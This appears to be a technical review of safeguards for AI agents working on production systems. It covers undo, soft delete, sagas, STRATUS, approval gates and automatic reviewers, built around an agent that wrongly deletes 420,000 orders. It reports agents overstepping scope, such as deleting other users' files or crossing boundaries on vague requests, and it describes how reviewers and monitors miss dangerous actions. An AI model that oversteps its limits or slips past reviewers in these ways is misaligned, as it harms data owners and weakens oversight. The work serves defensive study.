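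They also propose a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's tools that are read-only or reversible. An agent with 20 tools, 19 of them read-only or reversible, has a ratio of 0.95. The ratio doesn't measure how often the agent uses each tool or how much harm one use can do, so this agent could still destroy the orders table with the twentieth tool.

Tallam proposes that engineers classify actions when they write the policy, and that any action whose effects cannot be offset should require explicit authorisation. Even a system that relies on undo therefore needs some fixed rules.

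### Means of reversal

| Method | What it restores | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction abort | Everything changed in an open transaction | Stops working at commit |
| Point-in-time recovery | A whole database server at a chosen moment | Discards all later changes |
| Table time travel | One table at an earlier moment | Old versions expire |
| Undo stack | Each object the agent changed, newest first | Needs an inverse for every step |
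| Soft delete | Data marked as deleted | Ends with the grace period |
| Saga | An acceptable outcome for a process with several steps | Compensation is approximate and can fail |

Point-in-time recovery combines a full backup with a log of later changes. PostgreSQL writes every change to such a log before it updates the data files. Suppose the shop makes a backup at 02:00 and the agent runs the bad DELETE at 10:00. An engineer can load the backup and replay the log up to 09:59. PostgreSQL's log covers every database on the server, so engineers often restore to a spare machine and copy only the missing rows back.

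Time travel is quicker but usually can't go back as far. Warehouses and lakehouses keep a table's old versions for a limited time, and queries can read them directly. Snowflake keeps them for one day by default and for up to 90 days on its higher-priced editions. Iceberg restores a table by pointing it at an earlier snapshot, without copying data. An agent that can expire snapshots or shorten the retention period can delete the versions needed to undo its own mistakes, so those commands need separate protection.

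### A deletion that waits 48 hours

Soft delete postpones the irreversible step. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the workflow at Railway, the hosting platform that later recovered PocketOS's data. When someone deletes a storage volume, the following happens:

1. Railway checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account has two-factor authentication, asks for the second factor.
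2. A workflow gives the volume a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
3. The workflow waits until someone cancels or the 48 hours pass.
4. If someone cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
5. Otherwise, a second workflow disconnects the volume from its services and destroys the data on the host machine.

If the workflow fails, it clears the deletion time and reports the error. But the function that starts the workflow deletes the volume immediately if the caller hasn't requested a delay, or if the request lacks a user or the identifier of the change. A request that reaches this function by an unusual route could therefore lose its grace period because of a missing field. Refusing incomplete requests would be safer.

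The same idea works for rows. A gateway could rewrite the agent's DELETE as a soft delete, which fills in a "deleted at" column and leaves the orders in the table. A single UPDATE statement could then restore them. But the revenue pipeline and the billing job would skip the marked orders as if they had been removed, so the incorrect emails would still go out.

### Sagas and compensating actions

Some tasks involve several systems that can't share a transaction. For example, to fulfil an order, a shop reserves stock in its database, charges a card through a payment company and books a courier. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits such a process into smaller transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. If the courier booking fails, the saga works backwards from the latest completed step, refunding the card and then releasing the stock.

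Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced sagas in 1987 for processes whose steps programmers knew in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the system has to find the right compensations during the task. SagaLLM uses a language model to find each tool's compensating action and fill in its inputs. The later paper *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* objects that the model can hallucinate the action or the inputs. For example, a refund for the wrong amount would add a second error to the first. It is safer for each tool's developer to write its compensation and for a program to take the refund amount from a log.

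Compensation also requires knowing whether the original step took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on lost confirmations. In one example, an agent renews a subscription for $1,200 and the payment service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the service can reply. Retrying may charge the customer twice, while refunding a charge that never happened would lose the shop $1,200.

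Sah and colleagues ran pairs of trials, one normal and one with a lost confirmation. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal trials. When they completed the normal trial in a pair, they recovered from the lost confirmation in the other only 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying duplicated an external effect in 53.3% of trials.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. On the three tasks whose services supported these keys, agents recovered every time and created no duplicates. Across all 12 tasks, the recovery rate was 53.5% with keys and 42.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. A log kept on the agent's side hardly helped, because it couldn't show whether the remote change had gone through. The main experiment used two small Llama models, but commercial models showed a similar gap between normal work and recovery.

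*Agent libOS* (2026) reviews earlier systems and similarly concludes that a local transaction or a log of past steps isn't enough to guarantee the outcome of an external effect. That guarantee requires a specific mechanism, such as a compensating action or a service that recognises repeated requests.

### How STRATUS decides what to keep

STRATUS, which fixes failures in Kubernetes applications without human involvement, applies undo to a whole repair. One agent detects the failure, a second diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes repairs that make things worse. A conventional program decides which agent runs next, and the first two agents have read-only access.

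STRATUS measures how bad a state s is with a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

|A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments, such as a promised response time, and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

Each repair attempt is a transaction of at most 20 commands. STRATUS records the state before the first command, runs them all and measures severity again. It commits the repair if the system is still up and

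μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

Otherwise, it undoes everything.

Chen and colleagues give examples of both outcomes. In the first, severity starts at 12, which could mean seven alerts, three broken commitments and two unhealthy machines if all weights are set to 1. The agent stops new work from going to a faulty machine, moves the programs running there to other machines and starts more copies. Severity rises to 18 during the move and then falls to 9. STRATUS commits because 9 is less than 12. A rule that stopped the agent at the first rise would have prevented this repair.

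In the second example, severity starts at 15. The agent shuts down a service, switches it to a faulty program version and starts three copies. Severity rises to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS aborts and returns the system to a severity of 15.

Whenever the agent changes something, STRATUS adds an entry to an undo stack with the command, the affected object and the object's previous state. Suppose the agent deletes one running copy of a program and then changes a service's settings twice. The undo agent follows the stack mechanically, reversing the second settings change, then the first, and finally restoring the deleted copy. Kubernetes suits this method because engineers declare the state they want and the software brings the cluster to that state, so undoing a change mostly means declaring the old state again.

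STRATUS refuses commands that it can't undo and converts some others into reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also bans deleting a namespace, which is a group of resources. Chen and colleagues accept that these rules may miss some destructive commands.

The limit of 20 commands is a compromise, because a longer transaction allows a more extensive repair but leaves the system in an uncertain state for longer. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of steps allowed per problem, the success rate of STRATUS with GPT-4o rose from zero at 3 steps to 54% at 10, and agents improved little beyond 15. These limits applied to whole problems, so the results are only indirect evidence for a limit on each transaction.

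### The proof and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues call their safety property transactional non-regression. If severity is b when STRATUS first detects a failure, it never exceeds b at any moment between transactions. The proof goes step by step:

- At the start, severity equals b.
- When an agent only reads, the state doesn't change, so severity stays the same.
- When a transaction commits, the rule ensures that severity is no higher than before, so it is still at most b.
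- When a transaction aborts, undo restores the earlier state exactly, along with its severity.

Since each step keeps severity at or below b, any sequence of steps does too. The proof relies on exact undo and on a lock that lets only one agent write at a time. Chen and colleagues also assume the 20-command limit, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

The proof assumes that undo is exact, even after a crash. This is a demanding assumption, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult for application data and external interactions. The lock controls only STRATUS's own agents, but customers, engineers and other programs also write to a live system. The proof also assumes that nothing changes while the agents are reading, but a real failure can get worse even when no agent acts.

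The guarantee also covers only what other agents see between transactions. Customers use the service during transactions too, so in the second example they experience the failures reflected in the scores of 24 and 30.

The most serious gap for data is that the severity score can miss damage to it. When the agent deletes 420,000 orders, no machine fails and there may be no alert. Severity is then 0 both before and after the deletion, so STRATUS would commit the change. A team could add failed data quality tests to the formula, but the score could still miss damage that those tests don't detect.

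### Evidence for undo and retry

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures, and switched off parts of STRATUS to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Problems solved | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 of 13 | 69.2% | 812 seconds |
| One attempt, no retries | 2 of 13 | 15.4% | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 23.1% | 1,222 seconds |

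Retrying from the state left by a failed attempt solved only one more problem than not retrying. With undo, STRATUS solved six more. The best competing agent solved six problems in total.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The 69.2% comes from only 13 problems, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 91%. The model was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may make fewer mistakes that need undoing. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems with or without undo, largely because restarting the failed programs was often enough.

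Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) report newer results in *SREGym*, a benchmark of 90 problems whose team includes several of STRATUS's developers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of failures, the highest rate of any agent tested, which Clark and colleagues credit to its undo-and-retry mechanism. Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model, repaired 75.6%. When the researchers added small unrelated disturbances, STRATUS's rate fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code repaired 76.3%. SREGym didn't test STRATUS without undo, so these figures don't show how much undo contributed.

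The severity rule could misjudge a change when something unrelated affects severity at the same time. Suppose a correct repair lowers severity from 12 to 9, but an unrelated fault adds 5 before STRATUS measures the result. Severity is now 14, so STRATUS undoes the correct repair. An unrelated recovery can also hide the damage from a bad change, so that STRATUS keeps it.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under such conditions, with about six faults active at a time, but didn't include STRATUS. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and locating faults, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active. In two runs, the right response to a faulty program version was to roll it back. One agent did so within about three minutes, and the service recovered. The other tried three other changes first, and the benchmark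 removed the fault before the rollback could take effect. STRATUS might also struggle, because it took an average of 13 minutes per problem in SREGym, counting failed attempts, and faults in SRE-Marathon lasted 4 to 12 minutes.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but also left out STRATUS. The best configuration passed 64.3% of trials. Of the 1,948 failed trials, 507 still had damage from the original fault, such as duplicate or inconsistent records. Restoring a correct setting doesn't remove the bad records the wrong one produced. Some correct repairs also needed time to work through a backlog, and a severity check made too soon could have triggered an undo.

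### Restoring the orders table

In the duplicate-orders example, suppose the shop takes a snapshot just before the agent runs the bad DELETE at 10:00, and an engineer notices the loss at 16:00. The snapshot can restore the deleted rows, but not the orders placed in the six hours after it was taken, which number roughly 2,500 at 10,000 orders a day.

| State of the orders table | Rows |
|---|---|
| Snapshot before the DELETE | 10,000,000 |
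| After the DELETE | 9,580,000 |
| At 16:00, with the new orders | 9,582,500 |
| After restoring the whole snapshot | 10,000,000 |
| After adding back only the deleted rows | 10,002,500 |
| After also removing the 20,000 real duplicates | 9,982,500 |

Restoring the whole snapshot brings back the 400,000 genuine orders but discards the 2,500 new ones, which customers have already paid for. It also reverses six hours of changes to older orders, such as cancellations and new delivery addresses.

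With time travel, the engineer can recover only the missing rows. In Snowflake, the statement could look like this:

```sql
INSERT INTO orders
SELECT old.*
FROM orders AT (TIMESTAMP => '2026-11-03 09:59:00'::timestamp_ltz) AS old
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM orders AS cur
    WHERE cur.order_id = old.order_id
);
```

This statement keeps the new orders and later changes to the orders that survived. But if a support worker deleted 30 old orders at a customer's request that afternoon, it restores those too. A log of exactly which rows the agent deleted would avoid this.

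Neither method can recall the 5,000 incorrect emails or reverse decisions based on the wrong revenue figures, such as a stock order placed at noon.

### Rewind, repair and replay

Restoring a snapshot loses later work because it treats everything after the mistake as equally unwanted. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, proposed keeping that work by recording what users were trying to do. Their system logs each user request before it reaches the service. After a mistake, it goes through three stages, shown here with the shop's orders:

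1. **Rewind.** The system returns all stored data to an earlier state. The orders table goes back to its 10,000,000 rows at 09:59.
2. **Repair.** The operator fixes the cause. The engineer replaces the bad DELETE with a correct one, which leaves 9,980,000 rows.
3. **Replay.** The system runs the logged requests again on the repaired data. The 2,500 new orders return, for a total of 9,982,500.

During replay, the system also checks for results that differ from what people outside the system have already seen, and compensates for the differences. At the shop, the billing job would produce 5,000 statements that differ from the ones it had emailed, and the system could send those customers corrections.

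Brown and Patterson built a prototype for an email server. It slowed the server only slightly, and one disk could hold days or weeks of its log. But an email server is a favourable case because users reach it through two standard protocols with a small set of operations. A shop has many more kinds of request, and the log would miss any changes that scripts write directly to the database.

Replay must also avoid repeating external effects. It has to reuse the recorded result of each card payment, or it will charge 2,500 customers again. Some requests may no longer make sense, such as an order for an item that appeared to be in stock only because of the mistake. Brown and Patterson warned in an earlier paper, *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, that it is hard to separate recoverable changes from unrecoverable ones and to build undo that works at several scales.

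Agents add another difficulty, because a language model may respond differently when the same request is repeated. Replaying the request could produce new mistakes, while replaying the agent's original statements could repeat decisions that it based on the wrong data. NaSh has the model first write a program, which the system can rerun predictably. The program could still be wrong for the repaired data, so someone would have to check it.

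### Several agents at once

If several agents write to the same data, undoing one agent's work can damage another's. Suppose the shop has 100 units of an item. Agent A wrongly subtracts 10, which leaves 90, and agent B then correctly subtracts 20, which leaves 70. If the system undoes A's change by restoring the old value, the stock returns to 100 and B's change is lost. If it adds 10 instead, the stock is correctly 80. An undo stack that stores old values is therefore safe only if nothing else has changed the object since.

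Gyawali and colleagues suggest giving each file a version number, so the system can warn the user when a later action has modified a file that the undo would restore. That would catch the stock problem but not every dependency. If agent B has already written 200 invoices using a wrong price that agent A set, restoring the price leaves the invoices wrong, and the version numbers show no conflict. To catch this, the system would need a record of what each agent has read, as it would when publishing from a branch.

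STRATUS's write lock avoids such conflicts between its own agents but limits how much work they can do. If each transaction takes two minutes, all the agents together can complete at most 30 an hour. Separate locks for separate tables would allow more, but orders, stock and revenue depend on each other. Tallam lists coordinating one agent's rollback with other agents' work as an open problem.

Rollback also has to account for the agent's memory. After the shop restores its orders, the agent's notes may still give the row count from before the restore or record the clean-up as finished. Erasing the notes could lead the agent to repeat its mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores the environment and the agent's working context but keeps lessons from the failed attempt in a separate memory. That memory excludes claims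 about the current state, which the rollback may have made false. On three benchmarks of long tasks, the method raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points.

Few researchers have studied this kind of recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, such as memories, permissions and lists of commitments. Only 27 included any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or how much it cost. The low count is more striking because Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, but they describe it as an estimate. Their survey concerns the information that agents keep for themselves, so it doesn't measure how well companies can restore production databases.

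## Approval by a person or a second model

Rollback can restore the shop's orders, but it can't recall the 5,000 incorrect emails. Engineers who favour review therefore want a person or a second model to judge risky actions before they run.

The main argument for approval is that whether a deletion is right depends on its purpose. Deleting 420,000 orders is correct if an engineer wants to clear out old test data, but disastrous if the engineer wants to remove 20,000 duplicates. A row cap can distinguish these cases only if someone has already worked out from the purpose how many rows should be deleted. A reviewer who knows the purpose can also judge cases that no rule covers.

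The record often leaves out the purpose of a request. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the intended scope, and 132 of these broke limits that neither the request nor any earlier tool output had mentioned. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files, and it proposed deleting another user's files too. The person who makes a request like this usually knows the limit, even though they haven't written it down.

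### One approval from start to finish

A sound approval of the shop's DELETE could have six steps:

1. **Hold.** The gateway stores the tool call without forwarding it or opening a transaction on the live table.
2. **Dry run.** A program runs the statement on a branch and records which rows disappear.
3. **Show.** The reviewer sees the original request, the exact statement and its measured effects.
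4. **Decide.** The reviewer approves or denies the action, and the gateway returns the reason for a denial to the agent.
5. **Bind.** The gateway ties the approval to a hash of the statement, its arguments, the database and the list of affected rows. The approval works once and expires after, for example, 15 minutes.
6. **Recheck and run.** If anything in the hash has changed, the gateway asks again. Otherwise it deletes only the listed rows, and rolls back if the count differs.

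The fifth step prevents an agent from getting one statement approved and running another. The expiry time matters because customers and support staff keep changing the orders after the dry run.

The reviewer of the duplicate-orders DELETE would need this information:

| Evidence | What the reviewer sees | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | "Delete the 20,000 duplicate orders" | Gives the expected size |
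| Statement and target | DELETE on production orders that match on customer, day and amount | Reveals the loose definition of a duplicate |
| Affected rows | 420,000 of 10,000,000 | 21 times the number requested |
| Random sample | 20 deleted orders with their payments | About 19 have their own payment, so they are genuine |
| Later effects | Revenue rebuild, then billing emails | Nobody can recall the emails |
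| Way back | Snapshot taken just before the delete | The orders are recoverable |

The row count alone should lead the reviewer to reject this delete. The sample helps when the request doesn't include a number, but it can miss small errors. If the agent deletes the 20,000 duplicates and only 1,000 genuine orders, a random sample of 20 contains no genuine order 38% of the time, because (20/21)²⁰ ≈ 0.38. A sample of 100 lowers this to under 1%, but the reviewer has to read all 100 rows to get the full benefit.

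*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the typical approval prompt in production shows only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

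### What better evidence changes

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that automates the dry run for shell commands. Caper runs each command in a container with no network access, records the effects and gives a short report to a reviewing model. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

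In one test, a user asked for a database migration, but the command also dropped three tables. Claude Code's built-in reviewer saw only an ordinary command and allowed it. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so its reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

Wu and colleagues also paired 102 tasks containing a hidden harmful tool with harmless versions that used the same request and command. Without the effects report, the reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, and harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. With the report, those figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. These tasks favour Caper because the team designed them to hide harm from anyone who reads only the command. The results still show that a reviewer can be both too strict and too lenient when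 it can't see what a command does.

Better evidence also helps people judge agent actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median decision time |
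|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original limits and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each interface. Even with the best interface, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. Half the actions they reviewed were unsafe, and a reviewer who sees only one unsafe action a month may be less alert.

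### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic links this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after too many prompts.

The approval rate doesn't show how carefully people review commands, because most of the commands may deserve approval. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 commands are harmful. A careful user refuses those 10, plus 60 harmless commands that aren't useful. A careless user refuses 70 at random. Both approve 93%, but the careless user stops fewer than one harmful command on average. A high approval rate also doesn't have to come from fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewing model for its Codex agent approves 99.1% of the actions sent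 to it, and a model doesn't get tired.

A better measure is how many dangerous commands people refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

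This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 93%, though it probably exaggerates the problem because the testers worked in a test environment and had none of their own data to lose. Anthropic also used the result to support making its automatic reviewer the default. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, although testers with long sessions may have differed from the rest.

Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking, supports the same conclusion. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent an average of about 8 seconds on each and allowed 40.3% of the actions that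 went beyond the task. Twelve of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. If that action is excluded, the approval rate falls to 32%.

### Claude Code's automatic reviewer

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a reviewing model. Fixed rules allow some actions without review, such as reading files and editing code inside the project. The reviewer checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools before they run.

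The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the reviewer to approve a bad action. It also removes the tool outputs, which may contain an attacker's instructions. A quick yes-or-no check first flags anything suspicious, and the model then reasons at length about the flagged actions only.

When an action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in a person. If no person is connected, the session ends.

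Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Size | Quick check only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions. That suits a programmer who wants few interruptions. For a production database, a team might prefer to have a person review everything the quick check flags. The 17% figure is the most relevant to the orders table, but it comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%.

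In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The shop's DELETE could cause the same error, because the engineer did ask for a deletion. Even if the agent had counted the 420,000 rows, the reviewer wouldn't see the count, because it isn't shown tool outputs. Anthropic has since started showing the reviewer the repository's current state before commands that could discard uncommitted code. A gateway could similarly show it the row count before a DELETE.

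Yang and colleagues measured much higher miss rates on tasks that deliberately left the limits unstated. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's 28 of 35. When the team added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, the miss rates for the 132 actions that broke unstated limits fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. This supports the argument that a judge needs information about the purpose, but a second model doesn't automatically have it. Switching to stronger models didn't reliably help.

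### A small model that predicts risk

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster reviewer. It uses a small network that keeps a running summary of the task, whereas auto mode uses a large language model to reason about suspicious actions. Before each action, the network predicts the state that would follow and estimates both the risk that the action is immediately harmful and the risk that the task is gradually moving towards harm.

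DreamGuard combines the immediate risk with a long-running average and a recent average of the gradual risk. If all three have equal full weight, the formula is:

combined risk = 1 − (1 − immediate) × (1 − long-running) × (1 − recent)

With values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.73. A high immediate risk blocks the action, a high combined risk holds it, and anything else passes. Lin and colleagues used safe runs to set the thresholds so that only a chosen share of those runs would trigger an alarm.

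DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds to make a decision. On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data, it caught 96.3% of unsafe runs it hadn't seen before and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 96.4%. On AgentDojo, with the same thresholds, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 29.4% of safe ones. In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, it reached a safety rate of 72.9% and kept 90.4% of the agent's usefulness. Teams would probably have to recalibrate it on their own data before relying on it.

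DreamGuard's 29.4% false-alarm rate is per run, while Anthropic's 0.4% for auto mode is per call, so the two aren't directly comparable. If false alarms were independent, a task with 100 calls and a 0.4% rate would have a 33% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰), so what happens after a false alarm matters a great deal.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a reviewer that can answer "proceed", "refuse" or "update". An update explains the problem and asks the agent to revise its plan. For the shop, it might explain that the statement matches 420,000 orders and suggest checking payments. Across attacks on four agents, the reviewer cut the attacks' average success rate from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised completion of the legitimate task from 28.45% to 68.60%.

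### Cost, delay and independence

| | Person | Language model | DreamGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time | 33 seconds with full evidence, plus any wait for the person | 3.2 seconds in Caper | 0.025 seconds |
| Cost | About $0.55 per decision at an assumed $60 an hour | About $0.02 per task in Caper | Little computation per call |
| Knowledge of unstated limits | Good if the reviewer made the request | Poor unless someone states them | Poor unless someone states them |
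| Effect of long sessions | Attention declines | Auto mode's block rate stayed level | Risk evidence accumulates |

The difference in time grows quickly with volume. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 ran inside a restricted environment and 720 needed review. The model denied seven of those 720. At 33 seconds each, a person would need 6.6 hours to review all 720.

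A reviewer's independence is harder to measure. A second model can share the agent's blind spots, especially if both are the same model, as they were in Yang and colleagues' tests of Qwen Code, and so can a person. If the engineer also believes that two identical orders on one day must be duplicates, the sample will look fine to them unless it includes payments. Any reviewer, human or model, should get the evidence from the database and not from the agent's summary.

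Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily add much protection. Anthropic compared its testers with auto mode on the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode missed 116, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring both to approve would have reduced the misses to 110.

A second model can also block a lot of legitimate work. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,215 access requests with known answers. The best model wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. Requiring a second model to approve as well removed the wrong approval but wrongly denied another 171 requests.

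Some blocks happen because the reviewer failed to answer, not because it judged the action dangerous. With one review format, a small model that Jing and colleagues tested gave no usable answer for 117 to 124 of 160 cases, and the system blocked all of those cases. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer a stronger model, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage and the system counted each refusal as a block. A team that looks only at how many dangerous actions a reviewer stops could mistake these failures for strict reviewing.

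Auto mode is now the starting mode on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is consistent with its experiment if people review a few important changes carefully, but not if they have to click through hundreds of prompts.

### Fewer prompts and larger decisions

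One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises teams with too many routine reviews to first adjust the restricted environment so that common safe work can run inside it. Otherwise, users tend to turn off the prompts themselves. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

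Fewer prompts don't guarantee more care, though. Yan had another group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, including deletion. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the prompts for actions beyond the task, compared with 40.3% among people who were prompted for every action. The comparison isn't exact, because people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts, but it doesn't support the idea that people use the time saved to read more carefully.

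Another response is to require a person's approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first applies deny rules, then automatically allows low-risk actions and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by reversibility and by how much damage a mistake could do. The shop could let the agent count orders freely, have a model review small soft deletes, and ask a person about permanent deletes. The shop would have to consider all the effects of an action when classifying it, including the emails that follow even a soft delete.

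People can also review a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. This suggests they engage more with plans, though they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety, such as poor design. A plan also leaves out details that matter. A reviewer could reasonably approve "Delete the duplicate orders, then rebuild the revenue table", but a DELETE statement that removes the wrong rows can still appear to follow that plan.

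Plan approval is therefore safer when it sets limits that a program can enforce. The engineer could approve deleting up to 20,000 rows, only from the orders table, and only where each deleted order shares a payment with one that remains. The gateway could then run the correct delete without another prompt, and request approval from the engineer if the agent tried to exceed those limits.

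## Can harmful actions be recognised before they run?

Fixed rules and approval work only if a program or a reviewer can recognise a harmful action in advance. People who rely on them expect most harmful actions to look different from harmless ones before they run, in the type of statement, the table it targets or the number of rows it matches. If they are right, a good check should stop most of the harm and block little useful work.

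People who prefer isolated copies or undo expect harmful and harmless actions to look much the same until their effects appear. The shop's bad DELETE and the correct one use the same command on the same table under the same credential, and differ only in which orders they match. If that is typical, a check strict enough to stop the bad delete will often stop the correct one too, so it would be better to let the agent act where damage can be contained or reversed.

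### When the request leaves out the target

Some actions are harmful because the request didn't specify what they should affect. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced UnderSpecBench to measure what coding agents do with such requests. It contains 69 operations tasks, such as deleting stale code branches, restarting a service or shortening the retention period of debug logs. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour.

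The team wrote 32 versions of the request for each task, which makes 2,208 prompts. The versions differ in three ways:

- **Intent** has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague wish.
- **Target** has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius** has two levels, a contained system and a shared or production one.

The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the wording. The agents worked in isolated containers and ran commands without anyone approving them. Simple tools such as Git were real, while heavier ones such as Kubernetes were simulated.

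A program compared the system's state before and after each run, and checked the changes against lists of objects the agent should change and objects it should leave alone. A run crossed a boundary if the agent changed the wrong object, or if its action was broader or more destructive than the task required. A run was a safe success if the agent performed only the intended action.

| Agent and model | Acted | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, as a share of runs in which it acted |
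|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% |

When the agents acted, they crossed a boundary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time. Most of the prompts were vague on purpose, so these rates don't predict how often agents overreach at work.

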